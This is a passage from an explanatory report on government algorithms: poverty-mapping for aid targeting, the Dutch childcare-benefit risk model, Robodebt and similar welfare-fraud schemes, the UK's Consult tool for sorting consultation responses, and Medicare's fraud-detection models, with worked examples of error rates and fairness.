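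In January 2021, Nigeria adopted satellite maps to direct aid to the urban poor, although the ten-country comparison found that maps of Nigeria were less accurate in towns than in the countryside. The alternative was the latest large household survey, which had visited only 13.8 percent of Nigeria's wards, its smallest districts, according to Smythe and Blumenstock (2022), in *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*. They checked both sources against a separate survey of 22,110 households and found that the satellite estimates were about as accurate in wards that the first survey had missed as they were overall.

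In a simulated programme paying 7.3 million people in Nigeria, choosing wards by satellite would send about 6.75 million payments to poor people, compared with 5.79 million if wards were chosen from the survey, with guesses for those missing from it. That is a large gain, but more than 66 million poor Nigerians would receive nothing either way, because the simulated budget covered only a tenth of the country's poor.

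### Tracking change over ten years

Maps can be accurate in each of two years and still measure the change between them poorly. Suppose the standard deviation of village wealth is again 10 and a model explains 85 percent of the variance each year. The error variance is then 15 in each year, and 30 for the difference if the errors are independent. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 5, their variance is only 25, so the estimated changes would be less accurate than assuming that every village changed by the average amount.

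Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues made considerable progress in tracking changes in wealth with *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026). They first trained their model, Tempov, on three million pairs of images showing the same place in different seasons of one year, to teach it to ignore seasonal changes such as crops turning green. They then fitted it to census data on household possessions. The model explained 69 percent of the variation in how places' wealth changed in Malawi between 2008 and 2018, and 46 percent in Mozambique between 2007 and 2017. Several older models did little better than chance.

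These results required full censuses from both years. When the researchers gave Tempov only 5 percent of the earlier census, it explained about 30 percent of the change in each country. Its estimates still have predictive value, but a ministry should not use them to judge the progress of a single village. Tempov also measures possessions and housing, which may change little when a lockdown cuts people's pay for three months. Phone records are better suited to detecting sudden losses, and the Novissi team proposes, but did not test, training a model to find people whose consumption has fallen most.

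### The surveys behind the maps

All of these models learn from ground truth, meaning direct measurements such as household interviews. For poor countries, much of it comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS). Interviewers have carried out these surveys in more than 90 countries, roughly every five years, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. The American aid agency USAID was their main funder until February 2025. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reported that the Trump administration cancelled a $236.8 million contract and halted more than two dozen surveys.

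The surveys have partly recovered. The DHS Program received a three-year emergency grant from the Gates Foundation in July 2025, and other donors and governments have paid to finish selected surveys. By mid-2026 the program had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way, according to PRB's *Charting a path forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys program*, but its scope was narrower and funding was slowing. The US State Department has since invited applications for work on population surveys, but KFF's *The Advancing Global Health Annual Program Statement (AGH/APS) Mechanism* found no announced awards. Pettersson and colleagues had thought new DHS data unlikely after the cuts, which now looks too pessimistic.

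Better models can partly make up for missing surveys. In Malawi, after training on the 2008 census, Tempov needed only 144 newly surveyed places to match other models that used ten times as many. It could also rank places by wealth in African countries whose surveys were not in its training data, though it was less reliable at estimating their absolute wealth. A government without a survey could therefore use it to choose which districts to help first, but not to report how many of its people are poor. Other refinements have achieved less. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (Pettersson and Daoud, 2025) linked surveyed places to unsurveyed ones nearby and improved accuracy only slightly.

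The relationship between poverty and the data a model uses also changes over time. In Togo, using a model and phone records that were about 18 months old reduced the share of payments reaching the poorest by 10 to 14 percent, which cancelled most of the phone model's advantage over geographic targeting. The researchers knew this only because they had a new survey to compare with. Without one, officials would keep getting plausible estimates and have no way to discover the error, like the tax office in the toy economy that believed the link was 0.3 when it was 0.2.

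### Who can check a score

Anyone can download the satellite map of Togo, so a canton's leaders can see how it ranks and dispute the ranking. The researchers cannot publish the phone records used to score subscribers, because call records reveal where people go and whom they know, and outsiders can often identify individuals even without names. The records belong to two phone companies, and the researchers kept their copy on secure university servers with the phone numbers replaced by codes. They obtained consent from the people they surveyed by phone, but the model also scored millions of subscribers they never interviewed.

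Their article does not describe a procedure for appealing a score, though the programme may have had one. An appeal would be difficult. A rejected applicant could show an official her house and her empty grain store, but the model did not use either. To challenge the score, she would have to find an error among roughly a thousand numbers about her phone use, and correcting it might not change her score.

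The government could have chosen a rule that people can check. Paying those who spent least on calls and texts would have been easy to explain, but it would have missed 68 percent of the poorest, hardly better than a lottery. Paying farm workers first would have missed 59 percent, compared with 53 percent for the phone model. Officials could have applied this occupation rule without phone records, because the voter roll already listed occupations. But if the programme were repeated, more people would probably register as farm workers to qualify.

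## Welfare-fraud detection in the Netherlands and Australia

When a government uses scores to look for fraud, a mistake can make people repay money they have already spent, whereas a wrong score in Togo could deny an applicant a payment she had not yet received. During the 2010s, the Dutch and Australian governments both demanded large repayments from people who owed little or nothing. The Dutch benefits office used a machine-learning model to choose which claims to check. Australia used simpler software that spread a year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights.

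### The Dutch risk model

Dutch parents who use childcare receive an allowance that covers part of the cost, depending on their income. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance and checks most claims later. About 583,000 households received the allowance, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). Paying first helps parents but makes fraud easier. One gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and then sent them home with a little cash. When the scheme became public in 2013, politicians demanded a crackdown.

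That April the benefits office began using a model to score claims for childcare and rent allowances. A finance ministry letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), describes how this worked. Staff gave the model thousands of earlier claims that they had judged correct or incorrect, and it learned which indicators separated the two. The indicators included income, existing benefit debts, single parenthood and the distance between home and childcare. Each month, before payments went out, the model gave every new or changed claim a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 percent scored below 0.2. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

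One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The office included it because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff believed foreign applicants made more mistakes. On the scorecard for May 2018, lacking Dutch nationality apparently added 8 points, while having it subtracted 1. People with two nationalities counted as Dutch if one of them was Dutch. As the model received more examples of correct claims by foreigners, the indicator lost its predictive value, and the office dropped it for childcare in October 2018. The data protection authority later ruled its use unlawful and discriminatory.

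After nationality was removed, the model still used information related to it. In a second letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the ministry acknowledged that the model had also used the age of a person's citizen number, which showed how long they had been in the country.

Staff checked about 79,000 people between 2014 and 2019 because the model had selected them. Single people, people on low incomes and foreigners were over-represented among them. Some of this was expected, since people with low incomes receive the largest allowances, but the ministry could not rule out bias. The model also learned from claims it had selected. If staff check foreigners more often, they find more of the foreigners' mistakes, and a model trained on those results will select still more foreigners. The office also trained the model on some randomly chosen claims, which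 would have weakened this effect.

### One mistake, a whole year's money

Staff decided whether someone with a high score kept the allowance, but they did not know the score or the reason for it. They checked the claim against the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. Meanwhile, the office withheld the new allowance or the increase, sometimes for months.

The worst harm came from how officials responded to mistakes. Suppose a family's childcare cost €11,000 a year. The allowance covered €10,000, and the parents had to pay the other €1,000 but could prove paying only €900. Under the "all or nothing" rule, they had to repay the whole €10,000. If the office had reduced the allowance in proportion to the missing payment, they would have owed about €91.

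Even trivial mistakes could lead to full repayment. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024) lists a wrong date of birth, a wrong hourly rate and a missing signature among them. The office also lost documents parents had sent, then treated the parents as having no proof.

A separate fraud team investigated childcare agencies and the parents who used them. It followed an "80/20" approach, assuming that about four in five parents linked to a suspect agency were cheating and accepting that innocent parents would suffer too. Officials also labelled many parents malicious or grossly negligent, which barred them from repaying in instalments. The courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that the law allowed proportionate repayment. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House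 of Representatives inquiry, the courts had applied the law more ruthlessly than its text required.

The model seems to have been a small but important part of the scandal. Amnesty International describes it that way in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a list of questions and answers about its research, although its *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argued that discrimination was central to the model's design. If repayments had been proportionate, the family in the example would still have had an unfair check, but their bill would have been €91. The fraud team would still have taken whole allowances from parents without the model. The several hundred families whose treatment the national ombudsman criticized in 2017 had been subjects of one of the team's investigations.

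The two can't be completely separated, because the benefits office also passed the model's scores to fraud investigators. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that it had not done this, and corrected itself four months later.

### The inquiries and the compensation

The 2020 inquiry found that parliament, the administration and the courts had breached basic principles of the rule of law, and that for years parents "never had a chance". It did not examine the use of nationality in risk profiles, which was outside its remit. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. A second, broader inquiry into fraud policy reported in February 2024. According to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, that inquiry concluded that the government had treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters, and that the underlying patterns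 persisted.

Officials had also made the problem hard to find. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits office withdrew that statement in April 2019. When a member of parliament asked to see the model, the ministry said it could not turn the software into readable documents and instead sent more than seventy documents about it.

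About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government recognized more than 43,000 as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). By March 2026 they had received just over €40,000 each on average. Some 19,000 had asked for more to cover losses such as a home or a job, and 3,300 had received it. Another official notice, Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), puts the minimum payment at €30,000 and the number of pending objections at about 7,400.

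The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the government had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 people as victims. The figure, repeated in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), is an informed estimate from seven people closely involved in assessing the claims, not the result of an audit. Internal memos had warned of the problem. The government will not reclaim the money. If the estimate is right, nearly half of the recognized victims should not have qualified, and their claims delayed help for the others. Like the old repayment rule, the scheme is all or nothing, because a parent either receives at least €30,000 or does not qualify.

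The state's liability may still grow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to three children of a mother caught up in the scandal. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling in their parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. The mother had already received €197,092 and the children €6,000 to €8,000 each, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The court treated the family as exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own cases.

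### SyRI, Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Other Dutch fraud systems failed for different reasons. SyRI, which was based on a 2014 law, let government bodies combine records on work, tax, benefits, housing, debts and much else to identify people at risk of committing fraud. They used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. The government did not disclose the risk model or the indicators, or tell people when the system had flagged them. Officials argued that anyone who knew the indicators could adjust their behaviour, much as participants in the Nairobi experiment did when they learned the app's formula.

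In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life, because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The court noted a risk of discrimination, but could not establish whether any had occurred. The Justice Gap's *AI fraud detection system under fire for bias against vulnerable groups* (2025) therefore wrongly describes SyRI as "ruled discriminatory". De Volkskrant had reported in 2019 that SyRI's projects had found no new cases of fraud.

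From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, WIRED and several Dutch outlets obtained the model and its training data, and published their analysis in 2023. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' impressions, and was trained on 12,707 past investigations. By changing one characteristic at a time and recalculating the score, the journalists found that being a woman, having children or speaking little Dutch raised a person's risk score. Outside experts judged that the model did little better than picking people at random. The city had already suspended it after criticism from its own audit office.

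Amsterdam then tried to build a fair model. Its system, Smart Check, reviewed new welfare applications using 15 characteristics, not including gender, age or nationality. In early tests it still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. Developers changed the weight of cases in the training data until this gap almost disappeared.

Even so, no model can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, with 100 wrong in group A and 50 wrong in group B. In both groups, a test catches 80 percent of the wrong applications and mistakenly flags 10 percent of the correct ones.

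| | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| Group B | 40 | 95 | 70% |

The test is equally accurate for both groups, but someone flagged in group B is more likely to be innocent. Making the last column equal would require treating the two groups' applications differently.

In 2023 Amsterdam tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported the results in June 2025. The city had hoped to reduce the number of investigations, but the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. It was also biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The city abandoned it.

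The trial gives reason to doubt that adjusting the training data can remove bias, because the correction did not carry over to new applicants. But Amsterdam had set a standard in advance, tested the model against it and stopped when the model failed. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

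### Robodebt

Australia's unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the welfare agency, Centrelink, which later compared them with annual totals from the tax office. Staff used to investigate the most suspicious discrepancies, about 20,000 a year, often by asking employers for payslips.

In 2015 the government began replacing this work with a scheme later known as Robodebt. Centrelink sent people letters asking them to explain the difference. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that were often years old, software divided the annual total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. At its peak, the scheme started up to 20,000 cases a week.

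Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is 13 × 2,000, or 26,000 dollars. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this looks like 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100.

| For each fortnight on benefit | True income | Averaged income |
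|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due | 600 | 150 |
| Benefit paid | 600 | 600 |
| Apparent overpayment | 0 | 450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the software bills her 5,850 dollars, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

The annual total can't show whether she cheated. Someone who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for half of it and hid the earnings would have the same total, and really would owe 5,850 dollars. As in the toy economy without a link, different conditions produce the same record. Only fortnightly payslips could distinguish the two cases, and the government had stopped collecting them and left that to the people it was billing.

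Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The cabinet approved the scheme from a proposal that did not mention this advice. In 2017 a member of the administrative appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that debts based on averaging alone were invalid. The department did not appeal, so no higher ruling forced it to change its practice. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way of knowing they could win. The department conceded the point in the Federal Court in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt.

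In July 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts. It also found that officials had misled the national ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The government had hoped the scheme would save billions of dollars, but the commission put its net cost at about A$565 million.

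The government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. In a settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021, it agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. After the royal commission's findings, lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

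Michigan had made a similar mistake between 2013 and 2015. Its unemployment system, MiDAS, could spread a quarter's earnings evenly across its weeks, and it treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud. The state reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided without staff and found no fraud in 93 percent of them. Michigan later paid $20 million, according to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian.

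### Why most flags are wrong

Even a fairly accurate test will mostly flag correct claims if few claims are wrong. Suppose a government receives 100,000 claims, of which 3 percent, or 3,000, are wrong. A test catches 80 percent of those, which is 2,400. It also mistakenly flags 10 percent of the 97,000 correct claims, which is 9,700. Of the 12,100 flags, only 2,400 are right:

$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.8}{0.03 \times 0.8 + 0.97 \times 0.1} \approx 0.20$$

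So a flagged claim has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, although the test classifies about 90 percent of all claims correctly. The table compares this test with some alternatives.

| | Claims checked | Wrong claims found | Share of checks that find a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 12,100 | 2,400 | 20% |
| Test that catches every wrong claim | 12,700 | 3,000 | 24% |
| Test that flags only 1% of correct claims | 3,370 | 2,400 | 71% |
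| Random checks | 80,000 | 2,400 | 3% |

Catching every wrong claim barely improves the odds that a flagged claim is wrong, because most flags come from the much larger group of correct claims. Reducing false alarms improves those odds far more.

The last row is the best argument for these systems. To find the same 2,400 wrong claims at random, staff would have to check 80,000 people, 77,600 of whom had done nothing wrong. With the original test, they would check only 9,700 such people. Anyone who objects to the test because four in five of the people it flags have done nothing wrong should also object to random checks, where the share is 97 in 100.

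The Justice Gap estimates that fraud and error cost the British benefits system £8 billion a year. Checking early can also protect honest people, because a mistake found in the first month creates a much smaller debt than one found after a year. The Dutch benefits office introduced its model partly for this reason.

Defenders also point out that people make poor decisions without software. According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds that the Dutch risk model would select applicants of foreign descent in 2014 were 8.4 times those for other applicants. For investigations by the fraud team, the ratio was 16.1. By 2018 the model's ratio had fallen to 5.7. At that ratio, if the model selected 1 percent of other applicants, it would select about 5.5 percent of those of foreign descent. These figures show that relying on officials' judgement would not have removed the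 disparity, but they don't prove that the model was fairer, because the fraud team and the model looked at different kinds of cases.

These arguments justify using a test to decide whom to check first, but not to decide who owes money. Unnecessary checks on 9,700 families waste some time if an official spends ten minutes comparing records for each, but if each check stops a payment until the family sends in documents, those families may go without money they are entitled to. Robodebt billed people unless they could disprove the debt, so every false alarm could leave someone with a bill for money they did not owe.

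### Britain and the United States in 2026

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model to choose which claims staff should review for Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department as saying that staff will make every decision and that reviews have already saved £1.7 billion. The department will keep some criteria secret to prevent cheating.

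The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that only 21 percent of reviews find a payment error, which is close to the 20 percent in the example above. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many claims contain errors overall. If 3 percent do, the department's reviews find errors at seven times the rate that random selection would, but if 20 percent do, its selection is hardly better than random. To find out, the department could review a random sample of claims alongside those the model selects and publish both results.

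An earlier tool gives some reason for concern. According to The Justice Gap, an internal review in February 2024 found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" in whom the tool recommended for investigation. The magazine says the tool singled out single parents, ethnic minorities and disabled people, while the Administrative Fairness Lab lists older people, disabled people and foreigners. Claimants can't easily find out which account is correct.

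The promise that staff will decide protects claimants less than it seems to. Dutch staff also decided every case their model selected. They did not see the risk scores, so the scores could not prejudice them, but they still applied a rule that took away a year's allowance for a missing signature. British claimants' protection will depend more on what staff may demand, how long a review takes and whether payments continue during it.

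In the United States, state governments run the food-stamp programme, SNAP, while the federal government has traditionally paid for the benefits. Under a 2025 law, each state's share of the cost will depend on its payment error rate from the 2028 fiscal year. A state with a rate below 6 percent will pay nothing, and one at 10 percent or more will generally pay 15 percent. In November 2026, Marketplace reported that states were spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that check applications for mistakes before benefits go out.

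Because the share rises in steps, small differences in the error rate can be expensive. A state that distributes $1 billion in food stamps would pay $100 million with an error rate of 9.9 percent and $150 million with a rate of 10 percent. The rate includes payments that are too high or too low, but wrongly refusing an eligible family does not raise it, because the family receives no payment. Federal reviewers measure wrongful refusals separately, and states do not face the same financial penalty for them.

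A state could therefore improve its figure by making fewer mistakes, or by turning away people with irregular earnings, whose benefits are hardest to calculate. An AI system that checks an application against payroll records and prompts a caseworker to fix a typing error would help both applicants and the state. One that stops the application until the family provides more documents could lower the error rate by driving eligible people away. As with waiting times in English hospitals, the published figure would not show which was happening, so states would also have to track how many eligible people they refuse and how many abandon their applications.

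### Seeing badly and blocking correction

Better information would have prevented some of these failures but not others. Rotterdam's model failed mostly because of poor information. It was trained on an unrepresentative set of past investigations, and its scores were a poor guide to who had broken the rules. Robodebt's failure also began with poor information, because a fortnightly benefit cannot be calculated from annual totals. With accurate fortnightly earnings, the software would not have billed the woman in the example.

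In the Dutch childcare scandal, better information would often have changed nothing. An official who knew for certain that a parent had paid €900 instead of €1,000 would still have demanded €10,000. The model was unfair to some groups, which was wrong in itself, but families were ruined because the penalty was far out of proportion to the mistake and no one would reduce it. Parents could complain, and courts heard their cases, but for years the judges applied the same rule as the officials.

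Amsterdam's model was also inaccurate, but it did little damage because the city measured its errors and could stop using it. The Australian government had similar evidence about Robodebt. Its own lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme started, and Carney explained it again in March 2017. Centrelink kept billing people based on averaged income for more than two and a half years after that.

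## AI systems that read consultations and Medicare claims

Governments also use AI to read material that their staff don't have time for. In Britain, a tool called Consult sorts the public's answers to government consultations into themes. In the United States, software searches for suspicious claims among the 4 to 5 million submitted each day to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Officials in both countries still make the decisions, but they increasingly learn about the answers or claims from the software.

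### How Consult sorts answers

British departments run 500 to 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Analysts usually read a sample, draw up a list of common themes, and then record which themes each response mentions. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, built Consult to do most of this work. The version the department described in May 2025 used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

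The software first labels each answer as for or against the proposal. It then gives the model batches of answers, asks for the themes in each batch, merges similar themes and rewords them in neutral language. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes could include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Officials edit this list. The model then rereads every answer, marks the themes it finds and gives a reason for each choice. Officials see how often each theme came up and can open the answers marked with it.

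Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in England and Wales in about two hours, at a cost of £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The government hopes the tool will eventually save 75,000 days of work a year. But in September 2026 the team was still testing it on a few live consultations, was taking no new ones, and planned a wider roll-out for 2027, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

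### What the evaluations compared

The published evaluations all come from the government, mostly the people who built the tools. In the earliest, from November 2024, two policy advisers labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided the correct labels. DSIT reported that Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 73 percent for the two advisers. The two advisers matched each other only 62 percent of the time, so there is often no single correct reading.

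Later evaluations give credit for partial matches, using the formula

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *P* is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose, and *R* is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. If a reviewer marks an answer with themes A and C and Consult marks only A, *P* is 1, *R* is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. The evaluators average this score across all answers. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits.

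| Consultation | Consult and reviewers | Reviewers with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | not tested |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Consult appears to agree with people more often than they agree with each other, but the design of the benefits test made this result likely. The 125 reviewers saw the themes Consult had chosen and ticked or unticked boxes to correct them. If two reviewers each independently changed a quarter of the tool's labels and never made the same change, they would agree with each other only 56 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75). Each would still agree with the tool 75 percent of the time, even if its labels were poor.

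The water figures are stronger evidence if the two groups of experts worked without seeing Consult's answers. The government also announced that Consult's answers matched those of one or both groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. This comparison unfairly favors Consult, because when the groups disagreed, its answer could match either one.

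The Department for Transport has built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute and tested it both ways. When reviewers could see and amend the tool's labels, it scored 0.93, according to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). When the department compared the tool with analysts who had worked independently, it scored 0.75. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the labels may not explain the whole gap, but if reviewers tend to accept the labels they are shown, one would expect a gap in this direction.

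The department also reports that its tool and human reviewers agreed on more than 92 percent of individual labels. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts agreement on themes that don't apply. If a list has 15 themes and the reviewer picks one while the tool picks a different one, they still agree that the other 13 don't apply, so they score 87 percent agreement even though the tool's answer was completely wrong. The tool's agreement with people was still rated substantial or better on a second statistic, which corrects for agreement by chance.

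Reviewers sometimes reject most of what they see. People who answered a campaign group's survey about disability benefits described how losing the money would affect their lives. In the first round of checking these answers, Consult scored only 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second round, its score rose to 0.86. This may have been because the themes were clearer or because the reviewers were more trusting.

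### Missing themes and changed rankings

The Scottish test also showed that Consult tends to miss reasons that are not on its list of themes. Both Consult and the reviewers could mark such answers "Other". Consult did so 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given". Some of these changes were reviewers' mistakes, and reviewers also used "Other" for answers that were simply negative. But in some cases Consult had recorded no reason when the person had given one. Reviewers later thought that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list, before they and the software shortened it.

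Makinson and colleagues conclude that the differences between Consult and the reviewers had a negligible effect on how themes ranked. In their example question, no theme moved more than one place, but the top theme changed. Consult put theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277, while the reviewers counted 250 for A and 329 for B, so a minister who asked what mattered most to the public would have received a different answer. In two other questions, one theme moved five places.

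The choice of themes can change a ranking even if the software labels every answer correctly. Suppose 300 people write about safety and 240 about cost, so safety ranks first. If officials split safety into staff training, with 160 mentions, and hygiene, with 140, cost ranks first. The Scottish reviewers split a theme in this way, replacing one that covered all legally protected characteristics, such as age and disability, with a separate theme for each. They needed that detail for their decisions, but a reader of the final ranking would not know how it would have looked with the single theme.

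On an ordinary form, people can see the categories and tell which parts of their answer won't fit. With Consult, they write freely, and officials and software choose the categories afterwards. Officials keep the full text, so they can correct a bad set of categories and count again, which a census office can't do if it recorded only broad castes. Officials could also try several sets of categories and publish the most convenient one.

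### Does free text preserve context?

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models can keep the context that official statistics lose. It starts from Scott's idea of legibility and a distinction popularised by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A thin description records a fact or behaviour without its context, while a thick one explains what it means to the people involved. For example, GDP records a house purchase as a sum of money, but doesn't show that a couple chose the house to be near a grandmother who could look after their children.

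Large institutions rely on thin descriptions because only people could write and interpret thick ones, and no ministry could employ enough people to do that work. Kommers and colleagues argue that language models partly remove this limit. A hospital system could learn from what patients say about their recovery as well as from readmission rates. Their position paper reports no experiment, and they list preserving context and allowing for conflicting interpretations among the unsolved problems.

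Consult only partly does what they propose. It accepts thick descriptions but mainly gives policymakers counts. If someone writes a page about what losing a benefit would mean for their family, an official sees only a few ticks in a table unless they open the response.

Officials were more likely to read some people's responses than others'. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, about 96 percent of them through campaigns. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. For answers that followed the questionnaire, staff used Consult to help find the themes and compared its results with human reviewers' on a sample. Experts spent 22 hours checking Consult's work. If that was their combined time, they averaged 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read most of them.

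Reading a sample works well for common views but badly for rare ones. If a share *p* of respondents hold a view, the number of answers someone must read to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

*n* is about 150 for a view that 2 percent of people hold, which is within the 100 to 200 answers that the Department for Transport recommends reading to draw up a list of themes. For a view that one person in a thousand holds, *n* is about 3,000. In a consultation with 50,000 responses, 50 people could make the same point without a reviewer noticing. Software has an advantage because it goes through every answer, and the department's tool also looks for rare themes. Without human help, though, that tool found only about 75 percent of the themes that analysts had identified.

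### How faithful are summaries by language models?

Researchers have found the same weakness in the summaries of public opinion that language models write. DeliberationBank, a dataset published in 2025, contains 3,000 people's opinions on ten policy questions and 4,500 people's judgements of summaries of those opinions. The researchers used these judgements to train a model to rate summaries by 18 language models, and found that the summaries persistently underrepresented minority positions.

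Summaries can also claim too much. In a 2025 paper in *Royal Society Open Science*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. A typical error was to turn "the treatment was effective in this trial" into "the treatment is effective". The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalize too broadly, and asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse. The tested models are now old and later ones may do better, but the newer models in the study generally did worse than the earlier ones. A consultation summary with the same error could present several residents' objections as the opinion of the whole town.

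Results also depend on the choice of model and the wording of the instructions. Joachim Baumann and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about one in three hypotheses led to a wrong conclusion, such as finding a difference between two groups where none existed. They warn that someone could make almost any result look statistically significant by trying a few models and rewording the instructions a few times. Comparing the labels with a sample that people have labelled independently reduces this risk, which is a reason to give the Department for Transport's lower score of 0.75 more weight than its 0.93.

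### Medicare's 250 models

Medicare claims are much less varied than consultation responses, because doctors and hospitals describe diagnoses and treatments with standard codes. They are difficult to check because there are so many. In May 2026 Jeneen Iwugo, who heads the anti-fraud centre at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), said her roughly 500 staff face 4 to 5 million claims a day, according to FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now*. At 4.5 million claims, that is 9,000 per person, or about three seconds per claim in an eight-hour day. About 250 models run each day to identify where the risk seems greatest, and staff then decide whether to stop a payment or investigate the provider.

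Iwugo's staff therefore look at almost none of the claims. The models' flags don't establish that anyone committed fraud, but they largely determine whom staff suspect. Investigators who check only what the models flag will not learn about the kinds of fraud the models miss. As a partial safeguard, Medicare also reviews a random sample of claims each year. For 2024, it estimated from this sample that 7.66 percent of spending in traditional Medicare, about $32 billion, was improper. Much of this was due to missing paperwork rather than fraud. The review could also miss fraud if the forged records were convincing.

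Iwugo's claims about results come from the agency itself. She said the centre had doubled its return and recovered about $14 for each dollar it spent in 2024, and credited the "longer leash" it has under President Trump. But he took office in January 2025, so the 2024 figure can't show the effect of his policies. She also said a "war room" of lawyers, investigators and other staff, which meets for three hours twice a week, had saved almost $2 billion in less than a year. The real saving depends on how many of the stopped payments were fraudulent. She said the agency usually dropped cases with any legal risk before 2025, but now weighs the risk against the likely gain.

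### Prior authorization under WISeR

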